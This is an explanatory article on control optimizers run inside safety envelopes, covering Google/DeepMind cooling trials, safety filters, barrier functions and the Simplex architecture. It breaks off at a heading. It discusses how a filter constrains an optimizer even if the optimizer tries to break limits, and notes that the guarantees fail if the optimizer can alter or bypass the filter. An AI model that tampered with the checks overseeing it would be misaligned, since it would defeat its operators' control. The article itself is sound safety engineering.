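# Control optimizers inside safety limits: data-centre cooling, tokamak plasma and industrial plants

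## What a control optimizer is and what surrounds it

A control optimizer is a program that runs physical equipment by repeatedly choosing the control actions that score best on a stated objective. The objective might be to use the least electricity for a given amount of cooling, or to make the most product from a given flow of crude oil. Some optimizers search for the best action each time, while others have learned beforehand which actions tend to score well. Control optimizers have helped run refineries for decades. More recently, they have controlled data-centre cooling and, in experiments, fusion plasmas.

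None of these optimizers runs its plant alone. Engineers write limits into the program, other devices check its commands, a simpler controller can take over, and people can switch the program off. Together, these safeguards form the safety envelope. These systems matter in debates about the risks of advanced AI because some participants cite them as examples of strong optimizers that caused no disaster. The strength of that example depends on how much of the good record is due to the optimizer and how much to the envelope.

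Google's data centres are the best-known case. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that advised operators on cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling equipment directly while operators supervised.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. The controller must adjust the currents in the magnet coils many times a second. A sudden loss of confinement, called a disruption, can put large heat and force loads on the machine. Research groups have trained controllers in simulators and then used them to control real plasmas.

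Refineries and chemical plants have by far the longest history with control optimizers. Badgwell and Qin write in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* that predictive control has been most widely accepted there. An optimizer in such a plant typically holds temperatures, pressures and flows near the limits, where production is most profitable, and the material in the pipes may be flammable or toxic.

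### One decision, from sensor to valve

Large cooling plants have at least two levels of control. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes a lower level of local loops and a supervisory level above them. Each local loop holds one measured quantity at a target value, called a setpoint, and the supervisory level chooses the setpoints.

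Most local loops use a PID controller, the standard simple feedback device. It compares the measured value with the setpoint and computes a correction from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. If the air leaving a cooling coil is a degree too warm, the controller opens the chilled-water valve. If the error persists, the growing sum opens the valve further, and if the temperature is already dropping fast, the rate term limits the opening. The calculation doesn't account for electricity costs or the behaviour of neighbouring loops.

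The optimizer works at the level above. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind program that ran chiller plants at two sites with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. Every five minutes the program receives about 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, and has roughly a minute to respond. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a full list of settings such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the flow through the condenser loop. Hand-written rules separately fix how many chillers run. Every candidate already obeys fixed limits on the settings; at one site, a chiller's water setpoint had to lie between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C).

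For each candidate, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next fifteen minutes and the highest or lowest values that certain sensors will show. The program rejects any candidate whose predicted readings cross a limit, with an extra margin where the networks disagree. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. One time in twenty, it tries a promising but less certain action to get new data to learn from.

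Suppose the optimizer chooses to raise a chiller's setpoint from 44 to 45°F. It sends the new setpoint to the building management system, the plant's own control computer, which applies its safety checks and may alter the command. If the command is unchanged, the chiller's controller reduces cooling until the outgoing water reaches 45°F. The warmer water slightly warms the air leaving the cooling coils around the building. An ordinary feedback loop at each coil, not the optimizer, then opens the valve wider to bring the air back to its own setpoint.

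Industrial plants have more levels of control. In a diagram by Qin and Badgwell, plant-wide optimization runs once a day, optimization of a single unit once an hour, predictive control every minute and PID loops every second. An optimizer can also replace the PID controllers. In an experiment at a Google data centre, described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues let their optimizer directly set the fan speeds and valve openings that PID controllers normally set.

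### How the two main methods choose an action

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. In the server-floor experiment, the program did this every 30 seconds. It started from recent measurements and used a model to predict how temperatures and air pressures would respond to a sequence of fan and valve moves. It then searched for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, which rose with distance from the target temperatures and pressures and with the use of fans and water. The program sent only the first move to the equipment, then measured again and solved the whole problem afresh, with about 1,200 variables each time. Replanning this often makes a crude model usable, because prediction errors have little time to build up before the program takes new measurements.

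In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, points out that this feedback grades an action without revealing what the correct one would have been. Training can happen in a simulator or on the plant itself. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), RL moves computation from control time to training time, since a trained policy need only evaluate a neural network, while MPC has to search. The same text warns that a policy may fail when conditions differ substantially from those in training. A second textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that policies trained inside a learned model take little computation to run, but their behaviour depends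 strongly on the model's quality.

In practice the two methods overlap. Its makers describe the DeepMind program at the Trane sites as RL, but it searches through candidates at every step much as MPC does. Lazic and colleagues call their MPC controller model-based RL because it learned its model from data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed RL unless a public primary source establishes it, although Luo and colleagues describe the controller's core algorithm as similar to their own.

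For safety, whether the program compares options when it chooses matters more than what it is called. A program that compares options can discard any it predicts will break a limit. A policy network on its own produces one answer, so its designers must either train it to keep within the limits or check its output afterwards. Luo and colleagues say they chose search partly because they found it difficult to build a policy network whose outputs would satisfy all of the many interacting limits.

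### The layers, from the inside out

A command from the optimizer has to get past several safeguards before it can do damage, roughly in this order: limits inside the optimizer, checks by the local control system, alarms and the people who answer them, a fallback controller, and finally interlocks and mechanical relief.

An optimizer's internal constraints are the limits built into it. They can be hard, meaning that no chosen action may ever break them, or soft, meaning that the optimizer can break them at a penalty. Lazic and colleagues set hard limits on fan speeds, valve openings and how far either could move in one step, but only penalized departures from the target temperature. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions and 24 on future sensor readings. They could guarantee the action limits because the program controls its own outputs, but the sensor limits held only if the networks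 predicted correctly.

In Google's design, the optimizer runs in the cloud and checks its actions against a list of limits that the data-centre operators drew up. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own list before carrying them out.

*Control systems*, guidance for chemical and similar plants from Britain's regulator of hazardous industry, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes alarms as alerts to conditions that need timely action or assessment. An alarm only alerts, so protection also depends on the operator's response. The guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and that exceptional care might reduce this to one in a hundred. Operators can also act without waiting for an alarm; those at Google, for example, could leave AI control at any time.

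A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted program that can take over from the optimizer and run the plant, though less efficiently. In commercial cooling, it is usually the set of hand-written rules that ran the plant before the optimizer. At the Trane sites, those rules ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to let it accept the optimizer's recommendations. Control returned to the rules automatically if the optimizer broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The optimizer's makers or Trane could also switch it off by hand, and then Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

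Interlocks and relief devices come last. HSE distinguishes a trip, which detects that the plant has passed a set limit and returns it to a safe state, from an interlock in the narrow sense, which blocks a dangerous command before anyone or anything can carry it out. Plant engineers often call both "interlocks", which is convenient. The plant may also have purely mechanical protection that needs no software, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes a spring.

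Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms in Google's system. Only one, discarding actions in which the program has low confidence, is wholly inside the optimizer. The double check of each instruction is partly inside and partly outside. Most of the others are ways to monitor, replace or overrule the optimizer: continuous monitoring, automatic failover, a smooth handover, backup rules and human override. The list comes from a company announcement with little engineering detail, but it shows that the designers expected to need safeguards outside the optimizer.

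### Internal constraints and independent protection

An internal constraint limits the sensor readings that the optimizer's model predicts. If the model or the sensor fails, the constraint can fail too, and the optimizer may not detect it.

Luo and colleagues describe a case where this worked out well. They had capped the water in the common supply pipe at 45°F. The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, though both were measuring much the same water. The program learned this difference from its data and set a chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F at the pipe sensor, within the limit. This saves energy and is harmless if the pipe sensor is right. If the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have sent out water 2°F too warm, and every check that relied on that sensor would still have passed.

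Independent protection is a check or shutdown device outside the optimizer that acts regardless of what the optimizer has computed. HSE asks engineers to consider whether the controller and its protection share sensors, wiring, logic, actuators, power supplies, maintenance procedures or personnel, since any of these can disable both together. By that standard, Google's local check is only partly independent. A bug in the cloud program cannot remove it, which is an important advantage. But Gamble and Gao mention no separate sensors for it, and if the same engineers drew up both lists of limits, a hazard they overlooked will be missing from both.

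*Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, compares separate layers of protection with layers that share a control system. In its example, an accident would happen once a year without protection, and each of five added layers stops nine out of ten accidents. If the layers are independent, their factors of ten multiply and the accident happens once in 100,000 years. If most of the layers are in a single control system, the accident rate falls only by a factor of 100, because one fault can defeat all the layers in that system.

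Regulators therefore give the controller little credit. HSE does not accept a claim that an ordinary process control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, about eleven years of continuous running. For risk assessment, it treats such a failure as a cause of accidents and does not count the control system as a safeguard. American practice gives it slightly more credit. A screening table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists the basic control system as a protective layer that fails one time in ten, compared with one in a hundred for an adequately designed and maintained relief valve. Neither the HSE limit nor the AIChE figure for control systems depends on how well the controller optimizes.

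### What a safe record can mean

"It ran safely for years" might mean that no one was hurt and nothing broke, or that no measured quantity ever exceeded its limit. It might also mean that the controller itself never failed, so it always produced a usable command and stayed in control of the plant.

An optimizer can fail without breaking a limit, or break one without causing harm. Luo and colleagues accepted small breaches of some temperature and flow limits by design, so their program could break a limit and harm nobody. It could also produce no valid action and hand over to the old rules before any limit was in danger. A disruption in a tokamak built to withstand it is a failure of control, but may leave no damage. The number of accidents is the least informative figure for dividing credit among the layers, because it combines the work of all of them. A refinery whose trips fired every week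 might go ten years without an injury, and that would be to the credit of the trips. It would be more useful to know how often each outer layer had to act. HSE asks that protective systems indicate every such demand, so a well-run plant ought to have the figures, though its owner may not publish them.

Even with those figures, two comparisons are needed to show what would have happened otherwise. The first runs the same optimizer without the envelope. If it then breaks limits that it used to respect, the envelope was keeping it within them. The second keeps the envelope but replaces the optimizer with a poor controller, or one that issues commands at random. If that does no damage either, the lack of damage under the real optimizer is weak evidence of the optimizer's quality. If neither test does damage, the plant itself may be part of the reason, since a large volume of cold water can absorb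 the effects of many mistakes.

Nobody is going to remove the trips from a working refinery to test a controller without an envelope, so that comparison has to be made mostly in simulators. Lazic and colleagues did, however, run an aimless controller on real equipment, within limits. To collect data for their model, they let the fan and valve settings on a live server floor vary at random for about three hours. They kept each setting within a range drawn from past operation and capped the size of each step. The controller's skill cannot have protected the servers during those hours, because the settings were random.

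## What theory says a constraint layer can guarantee

Engineers can use control theory to prove that a layer of checks will keep a plant within its limits, whatever commands the optimizer proposes. This is a stronger guarantee than a test of random settings on a live server floor for three hours, which shows only what happened in that time. The proofs are sound, but they rest on assumptions that a real plant may not meet.

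A small example is enough to follow most of the theory. Suppose the temperature of a server hall changes at each step by this rule:

next temperature = temperature + 0.5 × (heat − cooling)

The servers give off 4 units of heat, the cooling can range from 0 to 6 units, and the temperature limit is 27°C. Cooling of 4 units holds the temperature steady, and full cooling lowers it by 1°C per step.

### The planning problem

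At every step, MPC looks for the sequence of inputs u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that has the lowest total cost over a horizon of N steps:

minimize ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1))

Here x(i) is the predicted state of the plant after i steps, and ℓ is the cost of one step. The sequence has to satisfy these constraints:

- x(0) is the state that the sensors report now.
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), so each state follows from the one before according to the model f.
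- u(i) lies in U, the set of inputs that the equipment can deliver.
- x(i) lies in X, the set of states within the limits.

In the hall, x is the temperature, u is the cooling, f is the rule above, U is the range from 0 to 6, and X is all temperatures up to 27°C. If the only aim is to minimize cooling, the best plan is to let the hall warm to 27°C and then hold it there.

With a short horizon, such a planner can make an allowed move that leaves it with no allowed move at the next step. Suppose the hall is at 26°C, the cooling is at 1, and the cooling can rise by only one unit per step. Even with the cooling raised to 2, the hall warms to 27°C, which is allowed. At the next step the cooling can reach only 3, and the hall warms to 27.5°C, which is over the limit. A program that plans one step ahead accepts the first move because it doesn't check the second.

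Designers prevent this by also requiring the last predicted state, x(N), to lie in a terminal set, from which a simple known controller can keep the system within every limit indefinitely. For the hall, the terminal set could be any temperature up to 27°C with the cooling already at 4 or more, and the simple controller would leave the cooling where it is. With this constraint, a three-step planner finds no acceptable plan from 26°C with the cooling at 1. From 25.5°C it finds one, in which cooling of 2, 3 and 4 takes the hall to 26.5, 27 and 27°C.

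The terminal set gives the planner recursive feasibility, which means that if an allowed plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The proof reuses the old plan. After the program applies the cooling of 2, the moves 3 and 4 remain. Adding another 4 from the simple controller makes a new three-step plan that also obeys every limit. The program may find a better plan, but it can always fall back on this one. The same argument works at every later step, provided the plant moves exactly as the model predicts.

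*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a looser terminal set, so its planning problem may have a solution at one step and none at the next. The program then follows the rest of the last plan that worked. If that plan runs out before the program finds a new one, the simple controller takes over.

### Why practitioners soften limits on outputs

Real plants do not behave exactly as predicted. Suppose someone props a door open and the hall jumps to 28.5°C. Even full cooling brings it only to 27.5°C at the next step, so no plan satisfies the limit. A solver with a hard limit then returns no answer, even though the hall needs full cooling.

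When no plan can meet the limit, the usual remedy is to add a slack variable ε ≥ 0 that measures how far a plan exceeds it. The constraint becomes "at most 27 + ε", and the optimizer adds a penalty of ρ × ε to the objective it minimizes. Some plan then always satisfies the constraints, and a large ρ brings the hall back within the limit quickly. Limits on inputs stay hard, because a valve cannot open more than fully.

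Whether the program respects the limit now depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose each unit of cooling adds 1 to the total the program minimizes, and the program plans one step ahead from 26°C, with no restriction on how fast the cooling can change. Two units of cooling keep the hall within the limit and add 2 to the total. No cooling takes the hall to 28°C, one degree over, and adds ρ. If ρ is less than 2, the program will break the limit even with a perfect model and accurate sensors.

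A predictive filter can be left without a solution in the same way. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a softened problem that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original problem can also be solved. They demonstrate it only on numerical examples.

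RL also has soft limits. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, count penalty terms in the reward among the methods that encourage a policy to respect limits without guaranteeing it. They also distinguish limits that must hold at every step from limits on a sum or an average. An average can stay within its limit even when a single reading is far above it. For example, nine readings of 26°C and one of 36°C average 27°C.

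### Safe sets and safety filters

A safety filter sits between the optimizer and the plant. It lets through each proposed action it predicts to be safe and replaces any other with a nearby safe one. To build a filter, a designer has to know the states from which the plant can still be kept within its limits.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep meeting them. In one of their examples, a car is heading for a wall a distance d away, and its strongest braking is 1 unit. It can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). A faster car that has not yet hit the wall is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because it can no longer avoid the collision.

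A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the plant inside it. The largest such set within the limits contains every state from which some controller could keep the plant within the limits. In the hall, if the cooling can change freely, this set is every temperature up to 27°C, because cooling of 4 always holds the temperature. If the cooling can rise by only one unit per step, the set is smaller. With the cooling at 1, the hall is safe only up to 25.5°C, and with the cooling off, only up to 24°C.

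These sets are hard to compute for plants with many variables. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the available methods scale poorly and may find a set much smaller than the true one. A filter can instead simulate the plant under the fallback controller, starting from the predicted next state, and check that the plant reaches a small region already known to be safe. In the simplest case, each check takes one simulation, but the forecast becomes less reliable as it gets longer.

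The planning problem itself can serve as a filter. In their 2018 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger keep the constraints and replace the cost with the distance between the first planned input and the proposed one:

minimize |u(0) − proposed input|

If a safe plan can start with the proposed input, the filter passes that input through unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the input that allows a safe plan.

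In the earlier example of the hall with freely adjustable cooling, the optimizer proposes cooling of 1 at 26°C to save electricity. The predicted temperature is 26 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 27.5°C, which is over the 27°C limit. Cooling of 2 gives exactly 27°C, so the filter raises the cooling to 2. At the next step, the filter will allow no cooling below 4.

This filter waits until the last possible moment. A control barrier function lets the designer make the approach to the limit more gradual. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In the hall, h can be the margin, 27 minus the temperature. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every input to satisfy

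dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but the permitted speed falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge.

Ames and colleagues prove that any suitably smooth controller that satisfies this condition keeps the plant in the safe set. If noise or model error pushes the plant out, the same controller drives it back. The function h is a control barrier function only if an input satisfying the condition is always available. For many mechanical systems, the condition is a linear inequality in the input, so the filter can find the nearest acceptable input by solving a small, standard optimization problem.

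The hall's temperature changes in steps, so a comparable rule would let the margin shrink by at most half at each step. At 26°C the margin is one degree, so the next temperature may be at most 26.5°C. The filter therefore raises the proposed cooling from 1 to 3, rather than to 2. This uses more electricity at this step, but the temperature approaches the limit more gradually.

Su and colleagues list barrier-function methods among those that only encourage safety, which seems to contradict the proof. The term probably covers two techniques. One adds a barrier term to the objective that penalizes dangerous states, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. The other, used by Ames and colleagues, enforces the barrier condition on every input while the plant is running, whatever the objective.

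### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A filter can also hand control to another program. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller chosen for performance normally runs the plant. A decision module monitors the plant and, when the plant is in danger of breaking a limit, gives control to a simple controller that engineers can trust.

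Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified routine lets it only rearrange the items, without adding, changing or deleting any. A second check confirms that the finished list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, and Sha points out that this holds for any fast program, or even for a person sorting by hand.

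It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but often impossible to tell whether a control command is the right one, so Sha uses a weaker test. The decision module rejects any command that might take the plant outside the region where the simple controller can stabilize it, and allows all others. His practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range that the older laws can handle.

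For the hall, the simple controller might apply full cooling. When the optimizer proposes cooling of 1 at 26°C, Simplex switches to 6 and the hall drops to 25°C. If the optimizer resumes control at once and keeps proposing 1, the cooling will swing between 1 and 6. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out equipment. Designers can reduce the switching by leaving the simple controller in control until some release condition is met, such as a lower temperature or an operator's approval.

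Even the fallback does not always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. The fallback proposes a plan, and the filter checks it before the system relies on it. If the next plan fails the check, the system can still follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

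### Why the optimizer's training does not matter

The basic proof assumes that the plant starts in a safe set and that the fallback controller can keep it there. At each step, the filter predicts where the proposed action will lead and allows it only if the predicted state is in the set. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The plant stays in the set in both cases, so the same argument applies at the next step.

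None of these steps depends on where the proposal came from. The optimizer could be a trained network, a random number generator or a person. It could even be trying to break the limit, as long as it can act only through the filter. The designers can retrain or replace the optimizer without redoing the proof.

An aircraft filter has shown in practice that a constraint layer can prevent a crash without relying on the controller, in this case a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

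In their 2018 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger observe that most methods that rely on training alone for safety tie it to a particular policy, and so possibly to a particular task. A new policy or task may therefore need a new safety argument.

There is still a case for a separate layer, even though learned controllers have improved. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because full verification of realistic systems with learned parts remains out of reach. In its design, testing before deployment reveals how the learned controller fails and helps set the thresholds for switching, while formal verification supplies the limits that the monitor enforces. The paper is a research agenda that recommends this design but does not show how well it performs.

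Where such a guarantee holds, a safe record does not show how well the optimizer works. A poor optimizer could waste electricity for years without the data hall ever exceeding 27°C. It would also make the filter intervene more often. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how long the fallback is in control and how much the filter changes each command.

They also advise against a filter if a simple controller can do the job alone, because the filter adds cost and more parts that can fail. They don't regard a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller, since a real filter may not meet all the conditions of the proof.

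### What the guarantee depends on

As the hall example shows, a guarantee needs an accurate enough model, accurate sensors, enough actuator power, a safe state within reach, a hazard that the sensors measure, and an optimizer that cannot alter the filter.

Suppose the servers give off 5 units of heat and the model still assumes 4. The filter allows 2 units of cooling at 26°C, and the hall reaches 27.5°C. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* that models of working data centres usually have such errors because the plant's data cover only a narrow range of conditions, and because a model may omit sunlight through windows, heat through walls or the body heat of staff.

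A model does not have to be exact if the designers can bound its error. If they know the heat lies between 3 and 5, the filter can always assume 5 and require cooling of at least 3 at 26°C. The limit then holds across the whole range, though the system sometimes cools more than it needs to. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a statistical version of this method in their 2018 paper. They surround the predicted path with a band that should contain the real path with a chosen probability, and tighten the limits to leave room for the band. Their guarantee holds only with that probability, and only if the model's uncertainty estimates are correct.

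Even with a perfect model, the filter can allow a breach if a sensor is wrong. Suppose the hall is at 26°C but the sensor reads 25°C. If the optimizer proposes no cooling, the model predicts 27°C and the filter accepts the proposal, but the true temperature reaches 28°C. At the next step the sensor reads 27°C, so the filter requires cooling of 4. That can hold the hall at 28°C indefinitely, while the plant's records show no breach. A one-degree margin would cover this error, but no fixed margin covers a sensor that is stuck at one value.

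A filter given bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A navigation fault could have led Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers therefore required the system not to act when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

The proof also assumes that the plant can deliver the cooling that the filter requires. If a fault cuts the cooling capacity to 3 while the heat is 4, the hall warms by at least half a degree per step. Starting from 26°C, it reaches 27°C in two steps and exceeds the limit on the third. No starting temperature stays safe for long, because no filter can make the equipment exceed its capacity. If the filter's model still assumes a capacity of 6, the hall can exceed the limit one step sooner, because the filter will accept cooling of 2 at 26°C when its model predicts that cooling of 4 will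 be available at the next step.

The operators may still be able to protect the hall by shutting down servers. If they can bring the heat down to 3, cooling of 3 will hold the temperature. But at 26°C they have only two steps to do this, so a shutdown that takes three steps would be too late. Some machines have an easier safe state than others. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so designers may use a safe circling path instead.

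A filter enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. The hall's filter would keep the temperature at 27°C while the humidity rose high enough to corrode the servers or fell low enough to allow static discharge, two hazards that Wang and colleagues mention. If the designers add a limit for each hazard, the limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that might have to cross a no-fly boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

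Finally, the optimizer must not be able to bypass the filter. If it could change the limit from 27 to 30, overwrite the temperature reading or keep the filter from running in time, the proof would no longer apply. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software around it, and that the simple controller always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. A bug in shared system software could stop both.

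Separate hardware reduces that risk. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the safety controller and decision module on a different chip from the complex controller. The paper uses this design to protect a plant against malware that has taken over the complex controller, a much harsher test than an ordinary programming error.

Auto GCAS does not meet this last condition, because it is designed so that the pilot whose commands it filters can switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. One pilot in a study of its development said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

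## Field trials in data centres and commercial buildings

Operators of a cooling plant can switch an optimizer off, so a company that wants to use one has to persuade them to leave it on. Google did this in stages, first with a program that only advised the operators and later with one that controlled the equipment.

### Google's recommendation system

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first program. The team trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy went to computing. Two more groups of networks predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, so that the program could check whether a recommendation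 would take the plant outside its operating limits.

Operators who knew the plant vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves, so a dangerous recommendation could do harm only if an operator approved it.

Google reported that the program cut cooling energy by 40% and the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. The second figure is lower because the overhead also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies unrelated to cooling. At a hypothetical site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in the overhead would lower its PUE to 1.17 and its total energy use by 2.5%.

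The published evidence is a graph of one day of testing, which Evans and Gao call typical. PUE drops sharply when the team turns the recommendations on and jumps back when it turns them off. Switching within a day helps rule out slow changes, such as the season, as the cause, but one day of testing is little evidence of how the system performs in other weather. The claim also varies, from "up to 40 percent" in one place to a saving the system could "consistently achieve" in another. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics have faulted the figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Evans and Gao don't report how often operators rejected a recommendation, which would have helped show how much the safe result depended on the operators.

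### Direct control and eight safety mechanisms

The operators learned some new practices from the program, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but said that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The successor that Gamble and Gao describe reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends its choice directly to the plant.

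With no operator vetting each action, Google relied on eight safety mechanisms:

1. Uncertainty estimation: the program calculates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two-layer verification: the program and the local control system each check an action against their own list of limits.
3. Constant communication: the program runs in the cloud, so it has to stay in contact with the plant. If the link failed unnoticed, the equipment could go on following an old instruction after conditions had changed.
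4. Continuous monitoring: the system watches for any breach of the safety limits while the program is in control.
5. Automatic failover: if the program does break a limit, the plant goes to a "neutral state" without waiting for an operator.
6. Smooth transfer: the handover avoids sudden changes, since a jump in many settings at once could itself disturb the plant.
7. Backup rules: the conventional rules on site can run the cooling whenever the program is not in control.
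8. Human override: an operator's command always takes precedence over the program's.

The failover acts after a breach, whereas the type of safety filter described in the previous section acts when it predicts one. Waiting for a breach is reasonable only if a small one does no harm before the backup takes effect. Gamble and Gao do not say what the neutral state is or how large a breach triggers the failover.

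Google also restricted the program to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. A poor choice within a narrow range is still fairly close to normal operation, so the restriction protected the servers from the program's mistakes as well as from extreme but efficient settings. Gamble and Gao said Google would widen the range as the technology matured.

The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures measure energy used per unit of cooling, so they can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data.

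That explanation is plausible, but there is not enough published evidence to confirm it. Google did not report results for a version of the program without the new data, and it compared the program with the plant's own history, not with another controller running in the same months. The season may also have helped. The nine months included a winter, and one of Google's operators praised the program for using winter conditions to produce colder water than usual.

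All of this comes from the company's own announcement. The company calls the system safe and dependable but doesn't report the number of overrides or failovers, so it is unclear how often the system handed back control.

The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the program was RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* casts doubt on the idea, but the similar algorithm of Luo and colleagues suggests that it was. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the results of actions and a program that picks the best, which would fit either RL or predictive control.

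Google's controller may still be running. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, as a system that processes thousands of measurements every minute. But the article's savings figures are from 2016, so it is weak evidence about what Google runs today.

### Two commercial buildings

The two trials by Luo and colleagues provide much of the detail missing from Google's account. One was on a university campus, where a chiller plant cooled several buildings, and the other was in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand for cooling changed more often there than in a Google data centre because people came and went. The program also had to coordinate several chillers.

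Each action consisted of 12 settings. At one site, these included a temperature for each of three chillers, the number of chillers to run, the number of cooling towers and their water temperature, the number of pumps on each of two water loops, a flow rate, and a pressure difference. The other two settings were for cold weather, when the plant can cool water without running the chillers' compressors. Even a coarse grid over these settings gives about 10 million combinations. The 59 limits on actions cut this to around 100,000 candidates.

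The other 24 limits applied to future sensor readings, which the program's ensemble of ten networks predicted. For each limit, the program kept a candidate only if

mean + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the ten predictions. The trials used α = 1, so the safety margin was equal to the standard deviation. For a minimum, such as the lowest permitted flow, the margin works in the opposite direction.

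The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the water in the supply pipe must stay at or below 45°F, and the program is comparing four candidates.

| Candidate | Peak temperature, mean (°F) | Standard deviation | Sum | Filter | Power, mean (kW) | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 | 0.3 | 44.5 | keep | 420 | 4 | 424 |
| B | 44.8 | 0.4 | 45.2 | reject | 385 | 5 | – |
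| C | 44.5 | 0.2 | 44.7 | keep | 400 | 8 | 408 |
| D | 44.0 | 0.2 | 44.2 | keep | 395 | 20 | 415 |

B has the lowest predicted power, and its average prediction is within the limit, but adding the margin puts it over, so the program rejects it. D has the lowest predicted power of the rest, but the networks' predictions vary more for D than for C, so the program chooses C after adding the standard deviation. On the one step in twenty when it explores, the program subtracts the standard deviation instead, which makes D the most likely choice. It still can't choose B, because it explores only among candidates that passed the filter. In the real system, a candidate had to pass all 24 tests.

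The margin measures how much the networks disagree, which may differ from how wrong they are. All ten had the same design and learned from the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. If the data contained a misleading pattern, all ten could learn it, agree closely and leave almost no margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger's statistical filter had a similar weakness, since its guarantee held only if the model's uncertainty estimates were correct.

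### Savings and breaches

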